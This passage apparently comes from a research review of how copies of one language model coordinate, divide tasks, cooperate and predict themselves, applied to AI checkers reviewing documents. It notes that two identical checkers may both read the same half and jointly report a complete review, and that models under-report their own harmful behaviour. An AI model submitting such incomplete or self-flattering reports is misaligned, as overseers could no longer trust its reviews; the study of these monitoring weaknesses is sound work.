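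The study covers two model families and one type of task, and a second reader model might project less, but the effect appeared in all four combinations of model and negotiating role, at 13.8 to 17.5 points. The study shows less clearly how much projection harmed the deals. Negotiations with more accurate readings captured the shared outcome somewhat more often (26.7% compared with 18.8%), but this is only an association.

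Li and colleagues suggest two remedies, which they did not test. One is to make a model's own interests less prominent in the prompt. The other is to have the model write down its guess at the counterpart's interests before it sees its own table. A similar precaution might help a checker, though this is an inference from negotiation to review. Before it approves a report that "old records" are gone from a database, the checker could list what is written in the report. If it had assumed that a backup exists, it would find no mention of one in the list.

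### Matching and dividing

When the counterpart is a copy, a model's own reasoning is a good guide to what the counterpart will do. Whether this helps depends on the task. Suppose two copies review a ten-page contract without communicating, and each has time to read five pages. One client wants two opinions on the same half and doesn't mind which half it is. Another client wants all ten pages read. If each copy independently chooses the first half with probability p, their chances of success are

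same half: p² + (1 − p)²

different halves: 2p(1 − p).

| p | Both read the same half | They read different halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 18% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

More predictable copies serve the first client better and the second client worse. The copies can't solve the second client's problem by trying to predict each other. Suppose one copy expects the other to start at the beginning, so it takes the second half. The other copy reasons the same way and also takes the second half. If they both anticipate this too, they both return to the first half. Each copy's prediction comes from the same reasoning as its own plan, so they still choose the same half however many further steps they take.

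*Theory of Scene* measured both kinds of task with a set of tests called DivvyBench. Two copies of a Qwen model had ten steps to deal with eight targets, such as areas to survey, and could not communicate. In the dividing version, a target counted only if exactly one copy chose it. In the matching version, it counted only if both chose it in the same step. A third version mixed the two kinds of target. The table shows how often the pair dealt with all eight.

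| Instructions to each agent | Dividing | Matching | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Predict the other agent and respond | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| Divide or match by role and a shared order | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

Prediction helped the agents divide targets but made them worse at matching. More than 90% of their predictions were right when they had to match, which they could do without predicting. Only about 30% were right when they had to divide targets, and seeing the other agent's earlier choices did not improve their accuracy. After a collision, two agents that revise their plans in the same way may collide again.

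More randomness can't make the division reliable. Two agents that draw independently from the same distribution over K targets choose the same one with probability at least 1/K. With eight targets, they therefore choose different ones at most 7/8 of the time. To finish in four steps, the minimum, they would have to succeed with eight, six, four and then two targets left, and the chance of that is at most

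7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 27%.

This limit holds for any model and any prompt, as long as nothing distinguishes the agents.

The method that worked gave the agents different labels and shared instructions for using them. One agent was the "Leader" and the other the "Follower". Both had instructions to put the targets in a standard order, then either split them by role or both take the first one, depending on the task. In the tabletop version of the test, with randomness turned off, the labels alone never produced a complete division of the targets, the instructions alone produced one in 0.7% of attempts, and the two together always did.

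The comparison somewhat favours the winning method, because its prompt supplies a convention that the other methods lack. But giving the predicting agents the same instructions for handling each target raised their success at dividing from 72.7% to 91.3% and lowered their success at matching from 86.7% to 68.7%. The agents still acted on private predictions, which could differ even when both had worked out the same order.

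Pairing different models also broke the symmetry, but it raised success only when the partner was capable. The prediction method's average success rose from 71.1% with a copy to 83.8% with a Gemma model as the second agent. With a smaller Qwen model, the average was 66.2%.

### Copies that know they are copies

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other players were running the same model. The copies played each game once, without communicating. A score of 0 meant they did as well as they would in a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The best joint result scored 1 and the worst −1.

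Several small open-weight models did well when they gained by acting alike. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored 0.7 to 0.9 in games that reward joint effort. In a game that rewarded different choices, Gemma 3 12B and two other Gemma models scored below −0.5. Scores this low can occur when copies of a model choose alike. In a simple version of the game, two players receive a point only when they choose different options out of two. Random choices earn them a point half the time, but copies that always choose the same option never earn one and score −1.

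The two hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, mostly avoided this problem. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the game that rewarded different choices. By the limit above, two copies with identical information could not score this high in the simple version, so some difference between them probably helped. One copy played as Player 1 and the other as Player 2, and they may have used these labels to choose differently. Sinishaw and colleagues told the models about their counterparts in every game, so the scores don't show how much this knowledge contributed.

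An agent can know that its partner is a copy and still not know which of several equally good conventions to use. In *Theory of Scene*, Hayler and colleagues (2026) told agents that their partner was identical, but the agents still did not settle on a convention. Longer reasoning may not help either. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the same answer as an unseen partner. Models from the same family matched more often than mixed groups, but more reasoning did not improve GPT-oss-120B's results. The model often wrote elaborate justifications and then picked the first option in a randomly ordered list.

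Similar reasoning is also risky when agents share a limited resource. In another test in *Theory of Scene*, five agents harvested from a common pool that regrew each round. Agents that predicted the others would harvest heavily took more themselves, and their pools lasted 32% of the game on average, compared with 85% under the role-based method.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Larger models overloaded it 72.5% of the time and smaller ones 53.8%. Suitably weighted random choices would have overloaded it about 26% to 31% of the time. The experiments were small, and the larger and smaller models also differed in ways the comparison did not control for.

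### Dividing a document between two checkers

These results suggest a risk for AI review, although none of the experiments in this section had copies divide a document and check it. If two copies are told to "split this contract between you and check it", both may read the first half, each assuming that the other has read the second. Two reports of "no problems found" would then look like a complete review, even though neither copy had read the second half.

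The closest tests are two of the DivvyBench scenarios, in which agents survey areas of a map or search rooms in a house. These are easier than a document review in one respect, because the agents can still see any target that nobody has dealt with and try again. In a single round of review, unread pages look the same as pages without errors.

Suppose errors are equally common in both halves of the contract, and each copy catches 80% of the errors on the pages it reads. If the copies read different halves, they catch 80% of all errors. If they read the same half, they catch 48% of all errors when they miss errors independently and 40% when they miss the same ones. If p is 0.9, they read the same half 82% of the time and catch 47% to 54% of all errors on average.

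When copies divide the work, only one copy reads each page, but a second copy may catch few additional errors. If missed errors in review were as closely correlated as the errors in Chen's comparison of copies and different models, a second reading by a copy would raise the share of errors caught on a page from 80% to about 83%. A second reading by a different model would raise it to about 89%. Copies may therefore be more useful on separate pages, and different models on the same pages. However, Chen's figures come from answering questions and could be quite different for reviewing documents.

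The simplest way to avoid gaps is for the user or a program to assign the pages, such as 1 to 5 for Reviewer 1 and 6 to 10 for Reviewer 2. Names alone may not be enough, since "Leader" doesn't specify which pages to read. Each reviewer should also list the pages it read so that a program can check the lists against the document. Both reviewers could still miss a contradiction between pages 2 and 9, so someone should read the whole contract for such errors.

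### What models know about their own similarity

A model might avoid some of these mistakes if it knew when its counterpart reasons as it does. In several studies, models were told who their counterpart was, with varied results. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), models were told that they faced either an identical copy or a person. When they had to match the other player's choice, models that were told they faced a copy reasoned more often about which option would stand out. Being told they faced a person had little effect. When models were told nothing about the other player but mentioned it in their reasoning, they mostly assumed it was another language model.

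In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two players who are certain to choose alike can only both cooperate or both defect, which gives them a reason to cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave nine models a score for how similar their counterpart was. Models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly to full cooperation once the score was high enough, while Gemini and Grok changed more gradually. Gemini, Grok and one Qwen model also cooperated when told that the similarity score was unavailable, so they were evidently responding to the mention of similarity itself.

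A model may cooperate with a copy of itself without expecting the copy to choose as it does. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's choices were more consistent with concern for the copy's interests than with an attempt to use the copy's predictability. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models played a repeated game about contributing to a common fund. Telling them that they were playing against themselves increased cooperation in some cases and reduced it in others, and the models rarely mentioned this information in their reasoning.

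Asking a model whether a copy is "itself" is also a poor test, because the answer depends on the definition of "I" the model has learned. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five open-weight models about another deployment with the same weights, context, goals and preferences. The models called it the same self in fewer than 1% of their answers. The figure was 70% after training on short dialogues that defined "I" as the weights, and 0% after training that defined it as the running process. A model could also deny that a copy is itself and still expect the copy to make the same mistakes.

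A model would need to know how it behaves to judge how similar its counterpart is. Blandfort and Pawar tested this knowledge in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) with 12 models and nine sets of behavioural tests. One set measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, in each of many school and university subjects. The models saw the exact test questions and predicted their own rates. On average, their predictions correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models.

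When asked about themselves, the models seemed to describe AI assistants in general. Their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour about as well as their answers about themselves did. Asking about agents in general also reduced a bias, since models reported less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves. Frontier models were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller ones, although the study could have missed a small improvement. On factual questions, each model had little to know that was specific to itself, because models largely found the same subjects hard.

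A checker's claim that it would not have made its counterpart's mistake is weak evidence that it would catch the mistake. Records of actual behaviour are more useful, and the checker doesn't have to be the one to interpret them. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models their own past results, the models' predictions of their own behaviour correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.19. Predictions by a separate model that read the same results correlated at 0.28. The average behaviour of the other models correlated at 0.53, without any need to question the model being predicted. But on one of two tests of whether agents break company policies, that average had no predictive value (−0.09), so predicting some kinds of behaviour requires a record of the particular model.
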